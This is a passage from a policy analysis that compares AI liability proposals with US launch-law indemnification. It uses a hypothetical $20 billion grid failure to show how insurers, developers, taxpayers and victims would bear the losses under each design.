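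Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House has also said it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who pays. Yet The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would discourage open-ended liability and free developers from responsibility when other people misuse their models. If the government relies on lawsuits to make AI safe, each exemption weakens developers' incentive to make it safe.

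### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals with launch law. A dash marks a point on which a proposal has no known term.

| Proposal | Duty to insure | Limit on recovery | Government payment | Safety condition | Covered harms | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch law | Up to $500 million per launch | None | Up to $1.5 billion plus inflation, if Congress provides it | FAA licence | Third parties' deaths, injuries and property damage | September 30, 2028, for the government payment |
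| Trout's 2024 scheme | Yes | Cap well above what developers could pay | For uninsurable risks | Insurers' requirements | Critical AI Occurrences | – |
| Trout and colleagues' backstop | Mutual insurance suggested | – | Above the private layers | Possibly security and transparency rules | AI catastrophes | – |
| Ball's certification plan | – | No claim against certified developers | – | Private certification | Misuse by other people | – |
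| California SB 813, as introduced | – | Certification is a defence | – | Private certification | Injury and property damage | – |
| RISE Act | – | Immunity, unless the developer was reckless | – | Published documents and warnings | Errors in professional use | – |
| Illinois SB 3444 | – | Immunity, unless the developer acted recklessly or intentionally | – | Published safety reports | Critical harms | – |
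| ARCH Act | None | None | None | None | Catastrophes above its thresholds | None |
| CLAIM Act draft | – | – | – | – | Harm to third parties from AI agents | – |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | – | – | – | Reasonable precautions against hacking | Damage and losses from hacking | – |

Of the laws and proposals compared here, only launch law combines a firm duty to insure with unlimited liability. An AI law could use that combination without promising public money, as permits for suborbital rockets already do. Launch law is also the only one with a fixed end date, so Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether companies still need the government's help. None of the proposals to protect AI developers has a comparable deadline, although AI is changing much faster than rocketry was in 1988.

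### A $20 billion power failure

Suppose electric utilities in several states use the same frontier model to control their grids. A fault in the model destroys equipment, starts fires and leaves hospitals without power. Investigators trace all the harm to that fault.

The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- The harm totals $20 billion. All of it is death, injury or property damage to third parties, and it happens within a few days.
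- Every victim sues the developer and wins. There are no legal costs, and no other company shares the blame.
- The law treats the failure as one event, and the developer has not committed wilful misconduct.
- The developer has $500 million of insurance under all three designs, and the insurer pays in full.
- Under the launch-style design, the government's tier is $4.0 billion, and Congress votes to pay all of it.
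- Under the nuclear-style design, five developers each contribute up to $3 billion after an accident. Together they supply $15 billion, about as much as the owners of the 95 reactors would. Liability ends at $15.5 billion, and the government pays nothing.
- Under uncapped strict liability, there is no shared pool and no government payment.

The first table assumes that the developer at fault can pay everything it owes.

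| Who pays | Launch-style | Nuclear-style | Uncapped strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer at fault | $15.5 billion | $3 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Four other developers | nothing | $12 billion | nothing |
| Taxpayers | $4.0 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Victims, in unpaid losses | nothing | $4.5 billion | nothing |

The nuclear-style design is the worst for victims here and the best for the developer at fault. If the government covered losses above the pool, as Trout proposes for uninsurable risks, taxpayers would pay the last $4.5 billion instead. The launch-style design fully compensates the victims, but taxpayers spend $4.0 billion that the developer could have paid. If Congress refused to appropriate the money, the developer would owe $19.5 billion, the same as under uncapped strict liability.

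Now suppose the developer at fault has only $2 billion beyond its insurance, and nobody makes up what it cannot pay.

| Who pays | Launch-style | Nuclear-style | Uncapped strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer at fault | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Four other developers | nothing | $12 billion | nothing |
| Taxpayers | $4.0 billion | nothing | nothing |
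| Victims, in unpaid losses | $13.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $17.5 billion |

If the developer responsible is insolvent, the ranking reverses. The nuclear-style pool protects victims best, because most of the money comes from companies that are still solvent. Launch law ranks second, but only if Congress provides the money. Uncapped liability pays victims the least, even though it gives them the largest legal claim.

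The assumption that every victim wins is generous to the launch-style design. Under launch law they might still have to prove negligence, which the other two designs would not require. If the rich developer's victims would all win or all lose together, and their chance of proving negligence was 50 percent, they would recover $10 billion on average under launch-style rules. A certain $15.5 billion from the nuclear-style pool would be better. The launch-style design would pay them more on average only if their chance was above

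$15.5 billion ÷ $20 billion = 77.5 percent

A real power failure would also cause a lot of purely financial harm, which launch law would not cover. If $12 billion of the $20 billion was lost business, the insurer would pay $500 million of the remaining $8 billion, the government $4.0 billion and the developer $3.5 billion. Most of the businesses would probably bear the $12 billion themselves. They would have a better argument for compensation under the ARCH Act, which treats significant disruption of critical infrastructure as catastrophic harm but does not explicitly include purely financial losses.

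The designs also give developers different incentives to prevent the failure. Suppose the developer could spend $10 million on tests that would lower the chance of the $20 billion failure by 0.1 percentage points, saving society $20 million on average. The table shows what the tests would be worth to the developer and its insurer combined, assuming the developer could pay everything it owed.

| Design | Value of the tests | Worth $10 million? |
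|---|---|---|
| Launch-style | $16 million | Yes |
| Nuclear-style | $3.5 million | No |
| Uncapped strict liability | $20 million | Yes |

Under the nuclear-style design, the four other developers would save another $12 million on average if someone ran the tests. All five developers and the insurer together would save $15.5 million, so they would have reason to insist on the tests. This is the best argument for the mutual that Trout and colleagues recommend, because a mutual could make testing a condition of membership. That condition would work only if competitors could inspect each other's models closely enough to know the tests were necessary, and were willing to expel a member that refused.
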